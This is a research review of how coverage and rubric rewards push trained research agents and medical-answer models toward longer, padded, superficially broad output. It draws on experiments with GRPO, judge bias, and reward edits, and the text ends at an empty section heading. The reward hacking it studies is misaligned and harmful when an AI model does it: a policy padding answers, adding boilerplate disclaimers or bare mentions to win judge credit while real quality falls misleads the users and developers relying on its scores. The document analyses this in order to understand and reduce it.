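# Length inflation and superficial breadth in research reports trained on coverage rewards

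## How a coverage reward scores a research report

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches many sources over a series of steps, and writes a research report, which is a long answer with citations. OpenAI released a well-known example in February 2025. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that works for 5 to 30 minutes and draws on hundreds of online sources. Newer systems split the job among several agents. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which planning agents explore sources and produce a research plan, and other agents research and draft their own sections in parallel. The system then reviews the whole draft and revises particular sections based on that review.

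Developers improve these agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes a report, a scoring procedure gives the report a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Policies often write more as training goes on, and it is unclear how much of the extra text helps the reader. The most detailed measurements come from medical and science answers of a few thousand characters, much shorter than full research reports, so it matters whether a result concerns short answers or full reports.

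### Why a report has no answer key

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check the answer. Unit tests can check a software fix, and an exact match can check a one-word trivia answer. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such tasks with "semi-verifiable domains", where grading takes judgment.

A research report may gather the right evidence and still cite it badly, or cite it well and ignore a contradiction between two of its sources. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) concludes that there is rarely a single reliable verifier or fixed reward for long reports. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open research agent of the same name, adds two difficulties. People who ask long questions rarely say what a good answer would contain, and a grader often needs current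 outside information to tell whether the answer is right.

One way around the problem is to train on questions with checkable answers and rely on the search skills carrying over. Most open research agents before DR Tulu learned this way. The alternative is to write a rubric listing what a good answer to each question should contain and have a language model check for it. OpenAI did both. According to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the training tasks ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended ones with rubrics, and a reasoning model graded the responses. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) calls rubric rewards an increasingly common way to train research agents.

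### Rubrics, judges and the two formulas

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A judge, which some papers call a verifier, is a language model that marks the answer against each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form of the reward as the sum of each criterion's weight times its mark. There are more elaborate ways to combine the marks, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still treats the plain sum or average as the default.

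Coverage rewards are attractive because small questions are easier to settle than large ones. Dücker and colleagues had two investment bankers independently mark 2,464 criteria on financial spreadsheets, slide decks and documents produced by AI agents, with 67 to 128 criteria per task. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the marks. Those files are not research reports, but it seems unlikely that two readers would agree so often on whether a whole report is "good".

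An answer meets a *presence criterion* by including something, such as a fact, a topic or a disclaimer, and an *absence criterion* by avoiding something, such as an error or an irrelevant section. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from medical rubrics. "Lists at least three symptoms of X" is a presence criterion, and a requirement that the answer not fabricate eligibility rules is an absence criterion. A *coverage reward* rises with the share of listed points that a report contains. Any rubric reward behaves largely like a coverage reward when presence criteria carry most of the weight, as they do in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.

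Two versions of the weighted formula are in use, and they differ in how they treat faults. Both allow negative weights, which mark things an answer should not do. Mahmoud and colleagues use:

*reward = (weight of desired criteria met + absolute weight of faults avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)*

Their judge gives each criterion 0 or 1, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. An answer earns credit for every listed fault it avoids, which means that even a blank page would score above zero on a rubric that lists any. Shao and colleagues use:

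*score = (sum of each weight × the judge's mark) ÷ (sum of the positive weights only)*

Here the judge may give 0, 0.5 or 1. A fault subtracts from the total, but avoiding it adds nothing, and the score can fall below zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the same denominator but clips the result to between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) explains that the division is needed because a question with forty criteria would otherwise produce much larger rewards than a question with five.

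The choice of denominator changes the scores much more than it changes which answer wins. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same answers both ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the untrained model got 0.212 with the positive-only denominator and 0.474 with the other. Let P be the total positive weight for a question, N the total absolute weight of its faults, and S the score with the positive-only denominator. If the judge gives only 0 or 1 for each criterion, the score with the other denominator is (P × S + N) ÷ (P + N). This rises linearly with S, so the two formulas rank the answers to any one question in the same order. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the two formulas were identical because every weight was positive. Their absence criteria took the form "contains no incorrect statements", and the reward was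 the share of weight met.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria. Nine are presence criteria, each requiring the report to discuss one subtopic. The tenth, "no irrelevant sections", is an absence criterion.

One report covers four of the nine subtopics well. It weighs the evidence on each, explains how the subtopics relate, and contains no padding, so it meets four presence criteria and the absence criterion and scores 5/10. Another report gives each of the nine subtopics a single paragraph and adds background that nobody asked for. It meets all nine presence criteria and fails only the absence criterion, so it scores 9/10.

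If the designer instead writes the tenth criterion as a fault with weight −1, Shao and colleagues' formula gives the focused report 4/9 and the padded one 8/9, which hardly changes the gap between them.

These scores don't measure how well the focused report handled its four subtopics. Once a report has discussed a subtopic well enough to earn the mark, more depth earns nothing, while a paragraph on a new subtopic earns a full point. The focused report would come out ahead only if the single absence criterion had more than five times the weight of each other criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the underlying property compensation, meaning that an answer that misses a critical criterion can win back the lost reward by meeting easier ones. A report could therefore skip the subtopic most important to the question and lose no more than it would for skipping a minor one.

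If the judge gave half marks for each thin paragraph, the padded report would score (4.5 − 1)/9, or about 0.39, and would lose to the focused report, which scores 0.44. But this depends on the judge withholding full marks from thin paragraphs, and on the criteria requiring more than a mention. If a criterion says only "discusses subtopic X", even a thin paragraph on X meets it.

Someone new to the subject who wanted an overview of all nine subtopics might reasonably prefer the padded report, even with its irrelevant background.

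### How small differences in reward steer training

Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the judge scores each one. GRPO then calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a separate term keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference model.

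If four reports receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. On the ten-criterion rubric above, a difference of 0.1 is one criterion, so one extra mention determines which reports training reinforces and which it discourages.

The advantages don't reflect the size of the gap between rewards. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 would also give −1, −1, +1 and +1, although these reports differ by eight criteria. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when a group's rewards barely differ, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. The textbook also mentions a proposal to omit the division, which has its own drawbacks.

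The basic form of GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. If a padded report beats its rivals by one mention, training reinforces its irrelevant background as strongly as the sentence that earned the point. Over thousands of questions, this effect should cancel out if irrelevant text is as common in losing answers as in winning ones, but not if it tends to appear in the same answers as the extra mentions.

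The other consequence is that a criterion affects training only when the answers in a group differ on it. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. If all 16 contain some padding, the criterion "no irrelevant sections" lowers every score by the same amount. Subtracting the group's average score cancels this penalty, so the criterion has no influence on that training step.

### Two separate faults

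The padded report in the example has two separate problems. *Length inflation* is added length that gives the reader little or nothing useful. *Superficial breadth* means mentioning many subtopics but explaining or connecting few of them.

Length inflation and superficial breadth can each occur without the other. A report that makes one careful argument and then restates it in an introduction, a summary and a conclusion is inflated but not broad. A one-page report with twelve headings and a sentence under each is short and shallow. A very long report may have neither fault if the question is hard and each page adds something. Word count therefore cannot show whether a report's breadth is superficial, and cutting words will not necessarily fix the problem.

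### Length growth before rubrics

Longer answers were a familiar side effect of training well before anyone applied rubrics to research agents. The reward then usually came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In the primary study of the problem, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of preference data. The average answer, though always far shorter than a report, grew on all three sets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (general questions), from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 on dialogue.

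To measure how much of the improvement came from length, researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length, set above the policy's starting average. On WebGPT, simulated human raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

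That result calls for caution because the simulated raters were language models, which Singhal and colleagues warn may also favour length. The length reward also did more than make answers longer. Its WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, yet they did better than the longest of eight samples from the original model, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues traced most of the length growth to the reward models, which had learned from the preference data to score long answers higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking, where reward rises without the improvement it is meant to measure.

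A rubric should be less prone to this, since its criteria name particular content and none requires a long answer. If answers still grow, there are three possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same report. First, the added coverage may be real, since a fuller answer takes more words, and the higher score then reflects material the reader can use. Second, the reward may be incomplete, because a correctly applied rubric can still reward inclusion and deduct little for padding. Third, judges may be mistaken, crediting points that the text barely makes or favouring headings, lists and tables, and a longer report gives them more chances to do so.

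## The view that longer reports score higher because they cover more

A report that answers all twenty-five parts of a question will usually run longer than one that answers ten, and a good rubric would give it a higher score. On this view, a sound measure would show a link between length and score. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research agents, argues from its own rubrics that each further fact or relation may meet another criterion, so wider coverage can take more space. Forcing every report to the same length would also change the test, because an agent would then have to decide what to compress and what to drop.

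Longer reports also tend to cover more when human experts write them, without any reward for mentioning more subtopics. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate. For each type, they used language models to extract the analytical questions that recur across reports. A typical report covers 54% of its type's questions, while the longest third of reports cover 63% and the shortest third cover 50%. Some of that gap may come from the kind of report, since reports on individual companies cover 73% and retrospective reviews only 33%.

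### The length figures from ResearchRubrics

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the link between length and score in full reports by AI agents. Its benchmark has 101 prompts on subjects from business planning to history, each with 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed and revised them with the first, and a third independently checked the final version. No language model wrote any criteria. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists.

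Each criterion has a weight between −5 and +5, with negative weights for faults. Weights of ±4 or ±5 mark the criteria that decide whether a report is adequate. A judge gives each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0, and the report's score uses the positive-only denominator described earlier. Sharma and colleagues also calculated a stricter версion in which a half mark counts as zero. They tested three commercial systems.

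| System | Mean length (words) | Score with half marks | Score without half marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 7,519 | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,270 | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1,829 | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Within the Gemini and OpenAI reports, length correlated with score at about 0.20 to 0.28. The correlation was lower for Perplexity, whose reports were much shorter.

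Sharma and colleagues argue that longer reports scored higher mainly because their content met more criteria, "not necessarily because evaluators prefer verbosity". The judge checks one specific item at a time, which they say leaves less room for a general preference for long text than an overall grade would. But they concede that the judge might favour length even on single criteria, and that settling the matter would take experiments that vary length while holding the information constant, so their explanation is plausible but their own data cannot confirm it.

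The correlations are also small. Squaring them shows that length statistically accounts for about 4% to 8% of the variation in scores.

The correlations are also hard to interpret because each system wrote one report per prompt, so each correlation compares reports on different questions. The agents did better on open-ended consulting questions than on technical ones. If consulting questions also draw longer reports, length and score would correlate even if extra length did not raise the score on any given question. The bias could also run the other way, because scores fell on questions that needed longer chains of reasoning, and those questions may call for longer reports.

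Gemini's reports were about four times as long as Perplexity's and scored 11 points higher with half marks. They were about 1,250 words longer than OpenAI's and scored only 1.3 points higher. Prompts had an average of 25.7 criteria, so Perplexity's reports had about 71 words per criterion, OpenAI's had 244 and Gemini's had 293. Seventy-one words is tight for a criterion that requires a supported comparison, so lack of room could explain some of Perplexity's deficit. Lack of room is less likely to have been a problem at 244 words per criterion. The three systems also differ in their models and search tools, so this comparison can't settle the question, but the pattern would fit extra length helping short reports a great deal and longer ones much less.

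The LongCat team at the technology company Meituan later tested 2026 products on the same benchmark. LongCat-DeepResearch scored 79.8, ChatGPT's research product 74.2 and Claude's 72.9, all above the best 2025 result. Gemini's newer product scored 64.9. The 2025 figures are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do, and the link between length and score needs checking on more recent reports.

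### Newer agents and a benchmark with almost no link

Wang and colleagues ran ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, as research agents on 99 financial tasks, which produced 989 full reports. Two judge models scored each report's completeness from 0 to 100 against requirements drawn from the expert reports. Longer reports scored higher with both judges. A report twice as long as another would score an estimated 6.4 points higher with one judge and about 4.0 points higher with the other.

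This is better evidence than the ResearchRubrics correlations because the analysis allows for differences between tasks and between agents. Wang and colleagues say, however, that the association does not establish that length causes higher scores. Two other results favour the coverage view. On the same task, agents that read more web pages tended to write longer reports (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that some of the length came from extra research. When the researchers altered reports, deleting relevant passages lowered scores, but adding irrelevant or repeated text did not detectably raise them.

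The two judges scored the same reports differently, though. One gave scores 8 points higher on average than the other, and the gap tended to be wider for agents that wrote longer reports, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents. Both judges applied the same requirements, so if they had measured coverage equally well, there would be no obvious reason for their disagreement to grow with length. Either the generous judge credits long reports with points they don't properly make, or the strict one misses points that they do make.

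Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, found almost no link between length and quality. They scored 800 full reports, 16 on each of 50 expert-level tasks. The correlation between word count and quality score averaged −0.02, and the rank correlation averaged 0.10. The ordinary correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50 tasks, so the low averages were not simply the result of strong positive and negative links cancelling out.

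DEER shows no link between length and score, but nothing else about it suggests that it is unsound. It more likely measures something different. Its judge uses guidance from a subject expert for each task and grades 101 rubric items from 1 to 10 instead of ticking them off. Of these items, 66 concern whether the report covers what it should, and 35 concern how well it handles what it covers. A thin paragraph on one more subtopic should therefore gain less than it would under a checklist.

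DEER shows that longer reports don't necessarily score higher when full reports are graded with a detailed rubric. It doesn't show that a report can cover more without getting longer. Its reports came from models and research systems of very different ability, and a weak system that writes at length could hide a positive link between length and score within each system's reports.

### When longer answers score higher but wordier writers barely do

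Correlations like these are easy to misread, as an experiment on much shorter texts illustrates. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Each of these six configurations then graded every set of answers three times, along with a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers.

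The judges were very consistent. They always gave the blank sheet zero, and they gave the official answers an average of 99.0% of full marks. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%.

On a typical question, longer answers scored higher. For each judge, Lin calculated the rank correlation between length and score within every question, and the six judges' medians ranged from +0.60 to +0.74. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 scored only slightly higher on average than GPT-5.6 Luna (0.875 against 0.868), although its answers averaged about 520 characters, 2.3 times the length of Luna's.

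Both results can be true because the calculations treat a win differently:

1. The rank correlation takes one question at a time. It compares the order of the answers by length with their order by score, and ignores how far apart the scores are. The median then describes a typical question.
2. The average score combines all the questions and counts the size of every gap. One heavy loss can therefore cancel several narrow wins.
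3. Suppose a concise writer uses 100 characters per answer and a wordy one uses 230. On two questions the wordy writer makes one extra point and wins by 0.9 to 0.8. On the third it misses the main point and loses by 0.8 to 1.0. The longer answer wins on the typical question, yet both writers average 0.867.

Lin explains the result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. On any one question, the answer that meets more criteria tends to be longer and better, so length tracks completeness. Between writers, length also reflects style, because one model may use twice as many characters as another to make the same point.

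Differences in style probably do not explain the whole effect. If Sonnet's three answers had been the longest on every question, and the two models had earned the same three scores, the rank correlation could not have exceeded about 0.48. Lin found higher values, which need a further cause, such as narrow wins and heavy losses like those in the example, or questions on which the two models' answers were similar in length.

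Luna's answers give the clearest evidence that the judges were rewarding content. As its reasoning effort rose from low to high, its average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 while its answers stayed near 230 characters. At high effort it also beat Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long. This supports the idea that judges with a good rubric score answers by the criteria they meet. It also weakens the claim that better coverage needs longer answers, since Luna improved without them.

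This is hard to apply to research reports, partly because a text of a few hundred characters has little space for background sections, repeated summaries or tables.

The judges also had official answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and these mattered a great deal. In a further test on twelve questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping any official answers left the judges' reliability almost unchanged, at 0.888 on a scale where 1 means judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answers as well cut reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. Research reports rarely have an official answer to compare with.

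Essays were the format closest to a report, and the six writers' essays scored within only 0.04 of one another, whatever guidance the judges had. The essays may have been of similar quality, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from bad. Lin had no human markers, so the experiment can't show which.

The nearly equal averages also don't prove that the judges gave no bonus for length. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse than Luna's in content, a small length bonus could have raised Sonnet's average to about the same as Luna's. This remains possible because the comparison has only two models and no human marks.

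### What changes once a policy trains on the score

None of these studies trained a model against the judge whose scores it reports. ResearchRubrics published its criteria in November 2025, after the three systems it tested had been released. OpenAI had trained its agent partly on other rubrics, so a coverage reward may already have lengthened the agent's reports, but the agent could not have learned to satisfy the ResearchRubrics criteria.

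Training can change why a report is long. If an agent adds a subtopic only when its searches turn up something worth saying, its longer reports will tend to cover more, and the extra coverage will tend to be useful. But a coverage reward that a bare mention can satisfy will reinforce unresearched mentions as well as researched ones, and the unresearched ones take less work. After training on such a reward, length and score may stay as closely correlated as before while the added text becomes less and less useful to the reader.

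A correlation among existing systems therefore cannot rule out length inflation in a trained policy, even if every point in the original reports was real. In a September 2026 post about rubric-based training, Scale Labs, the research site of the company where most of the ResearchRubrics team worked, warned that the training judge can keep giving higher scores while true quality declines. Older experiments by Singhal and colleagues also give reason for caution because much of the gain in reward came from added length, although they used short answers and learned reward models.

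## The view that coverage rewards cause padding even when the judge makes no mistakes

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward padding if the rubric lists what an answer should contain but few of the ways it can go wrong. On this view, the reward is incomplete, so a more accurate judge would not fix the problem.

### Why contents are easier to list than faults

Even for someone who knows a subject, listing everything a good answer should avoid is much harder than listing most of what it should include. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that an answer can be bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false in too many ways to list. When Shao and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on a single request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers), some of the resulting papers contained Python code,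 which few people writing a rubric for a survey paper would think to forbid.

Rubrics for full reports can start out just as one-sided. For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues had a language model write each question's initial rubric and asked it for the "ingredients" of a good answer. Criteria against particular faults came later, as those faults appeared during training.

The policy also doesn't see the rubric while it writes, so it has to guess which points are on the list. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained model the rubric for each medical question, its score rose from about 0.25 to 0.75. The model could evidently meet most of the criteria once it knew them. When it doesn't know them, covering more topics is a sensible way to try to meet more of the criteria.

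The rubrics in that study had about 26 criteria each, so with equal weights each criterion would be worth about 3.8 points out of 100. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting a new presence criterion and a 10% chance of breaking an absence criterion. On average it would gain 0.77 points and lose 0.38, so adding it would raise the expected score. A report can also lose the points for each criterion only once. If the judge marks "no irrelevant material" as either met or not met, the first irrelevant paragraph loses 3.8 points and later ones lose nothing more under that criterion.

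### A trained model that wins with the rubric and loses without it

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in medical and science answers of a few thousand characters. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. The training sets had 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), with all other settings the same, making four main runs.

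Three evaluation judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's in two ways. In rubric-based judging, they checked the answers against the rubric. In rubric-free judging, they saw only the question and the two answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities and overall.

The medical run with the strong training judge is the most useful one here, because that judge agreed with the majority of the evaluation judges on about 92% of criteria. With the rubric, the evaluation judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average rubric-free ratings were:

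| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges gave the trained model a lower overall rating. The other three runs showed the same pattern. The science run with the strong judge came closest to a tie, where the trained model won 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

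### Where the extra reward came from

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, from 500 questions, by what the judge has to check for each one. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The table shows how often the medical model met each type before and after training. Multiplying that change by the type's share of the weight gives the points that type added to the score.

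| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 | +0.37 |
| List of named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 | +0.32 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 | +0.42 |
| Topic mention | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 | +0.30 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 | +0.11 |
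| Correctness (absence) | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 | +0.07 |
| Constraint (absence) | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 | −0.09 |

The total score rose by 13.5 points, nearly all of it from presence criteria. Meeting all the absence criteria would have added only about 4 points, because the original model already met about half of them by weight.

The table also counts against the simplest version of the padding argument. Nearly half the weight is on specific assertions, such as the fact that blood plasma increases more than red cells during pregnancy, and an answer shouldn't earn that point just by mentioning pregnancy. Specific assertions also contributed more points than any other type, so some of the gain was probably real coverage. But the steepest rise was in safety disclaimers, and a sentence telling the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

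### Longer answers with more claims in them

Over the same run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To find out which criteria were associated with length, Mahmoud and colleagues compared how eight versions of the model saved during training answered the same 500 questions. They measured each answer's length and score relative to the average for its question, to control for differences in difficulty. Length had a correlation of 0.525 with presence scores and about zero with absence scores.

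This method removes differences between questions, but not changes over the course of training. Any two things that both rise during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Presence scores and length both rose, so a positive correlation between them was likely. Absence scores barely moved, so their correlation with length was likely to be near zero. The figures are consistent with answers growing longer because training rewarded the model for meeting presence criteria, but they would look much the same if answers had grown longer for some other reason.

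Style criteria, such as clear language and formatting, correlated only weakly with length (+0.113). A model might meet them with verbose, heavily formatted text, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, but these criteria added less than a point to the score, so they explain little of the reward that came with longer answers.

Answers with higher presence scores also tended to make more factual claims (correlation +0.439) and more wrong claims (+0.204), but the correlation between presence scores and the share of claims that were wrong was almost zero (−0.008). So the answers that met more presence criteria had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

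The drop of 0.85 in factual correctness could come from length alone, because the rating scale counts errors. The judges' instructions assign a 7 to answers with no detectable errors, a 5 to those with one or two, and a 3 to those with three or four. An answer with 20 claims, 5% of them wrong, has one error and gets about a 5. An answer with 60 claims and the same error rate has three errors and gets about a 3. A patient still has reason to prefer an answer with fewer errors.

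### The milder result on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench with the same trained model. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Without the rubric, judges again rated the trained model higher for completeness (+0.84) and lower for conciseness (−1.38), factual correctness (−0.42) and relevance (−0.27). The overall rating fell by only 0.24.

HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effects are consistent with this. The model never trained on those rubrics, though, so their balance can change its rubric scores but not the length of its answers or its rubric-free ratings. The shorter answers and higher ratings more likely come from the questions, which are conversations and may lead to shorter replies. The HealthBench result therefore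 shows that the problem carries over to new questions in a milder form, but not that training on a more balanced rubric would prevent it.

### How far to trust the rubric-free verdict

The instructions for the rubric-free judges end with a rule that a response listing many items but getting several wrong should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is defensible for medical advice, but it makes a long answer more likely to lose. No human readers compared the whole answers. Human experts checked the judges' marks on single criteria and agreed with them about as well as human graders agree with each other, but this is weak evidence that the judges are right to prefer one whole answer over another.

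Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once per setting, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the results. They describe the link between the rubrics and the longer answers as correlational. The 2,000-token limit may also have kept answers from growing longer. At a typical four characters per token, the average trained answer was about 1,400 tokens long, so some answers probably reached the limit.

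*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal with different models and three training runs per setting. After training on RubricHub's medical rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers four times as long. Its HealthBench coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which test whether the response makes the right decision for that user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever". It failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the response should not bury the referral in verbose text.

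The reversal did not appear in every field, though. Two judges compared the answers without a rubric, and the table shows how often each preferred the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so a coverage reward doesn't always make answers worse, at least as judged by models. In science, the result depends almost entirely on the judge. The medical result is the most consistent, and medicine is also the field where a decision buried in the text or an extra false statement probably does the most harm. A research report on a medical or financial question might carry similar risks, but these results come from much shorter texts.

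### Experiments that change the reward

An experiment that changes only the reward can show more than a correlation. The simplest one needs no training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a standard coverage reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, which is a rough measure of the noise.

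- Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points.
- Naming only the topic changed the reward by −0.4.
- Recommending a risky test that the patient did not need changed it by +0.3.
- Deleting the most important recommendation changed it by −0.9.

This is close to what the incomplete-reward view predicts. The reward rose with an addition and fell very little for a needless test or a missing decision. The 7.3 points may partly reflect the judge giving too much credit for a bare name. But no criterion forbade the needless test, so even a perfect judge would not have penalized it.

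In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on two rewards, using the same base model and collection of rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. One reward measured coverage alone. The other combined coverage with precision, defined as the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The model trained on the combined reward achieved about the same coverage with answers 2.6 times shorter. On medical questions, a judge working without a rubric preferred the coverage-only model to the base model 10.6% of the time, and the combined-reward model to the base model 68.0% of the time.

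If a model can reach similar coverage with less than half the text, most of the length under the coverage-only reward was not needed for coverage. This is the best evidence so far that the missing penalty caused much of the growth, though it again comes from short answers. The win rates call for more caution because they come from one judge, GPT-5.4, using instructions Mahmoud and colleagues wrote. The new reward also penalises unnecessary and false sentences together, so comparing the two rewards can't separate the effects of penalising each.

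In a smaller experiment, *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) added a penalty for omissions to a reward for writing short records of chest X-rays, which increased the pressure to mention all 12 findings on a checklist. Average record length grew in all three runs with the penalty, reaching 511, 608 and 687 tokens near the end. The three runs without it finished at roughly 414, 498 and 597 tokens. The ranges overlap, and three runs of each are too few to support firm conclusions.

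In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, making the medical answers 42% shorter did not improve their score on the physicians' criteria. Shortening an answer cannot add a key decision that it lacks. The paper attributes the loss in quality to compensation between criteria instead. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, the model recovered a third of the loss. This counts against the view that missing penalties explain everything, but two-thirds of the loss remains unexplained, and some of that could still come from faults that no criterion mentions.

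### Whether GRPO's own loss makes answers longer

The training algorithm may also encourage length, independently of the rubric. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of reasoning models, argued that the standard GRPO formula is biased with respect to length. The formula averages each answer's contribution over its tokens, so each token's weight is the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. If two bad answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −1/500 in a 500-token answer but only −1/2,000 in a 2,000-token one. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer less, and a model that often fails may drift towards longer bad answers.

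Among good answers, the bias instead favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger push. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on good answers would favour short ones, while training only on bad answers would favour long ones. GRPO uses both, and the advantages in a group add up to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the two effects roughly balance and that the bias does not affect GRPO training very significantly. However, the effects do not always balance well. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this averaging tended to give much longer answers when it was wrong than when it was correct.

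Under a coverage reward, longer answers will often score higher. Dividing by length then weakens the push towards long, high-scoring answers but strengthens the push away from short, low-scoring ones. The formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Experiments that keep GRPO and change the reward suggest that the reward usually matters more than the algorithm. Ryu and colleagues used GRPO for both of their rewards and got answers of very different lengths. Mahmoud and colleagues also used GRPO for both of their medical runs, and answers grew 4.1-fold with the weak judge and 2.8-fold with the strong one. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) used GRPO to train models on several rewards for long-form answers. Rewarding only factual support made one model's answers much shorter in early runs, because saying less was the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences. Rewarding only coverage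 raised coverage, but a measure of the answers' grounding collapsed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO but grew without limit under a rubric-based reward with no length penalty.

A bias that always lengthened answers could not produce these opposite results by itself, but it might add to growth that the reward has started. Repeating a coverage-reward run without the division would measure any such effect.

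### Whether models copy their teachers' length

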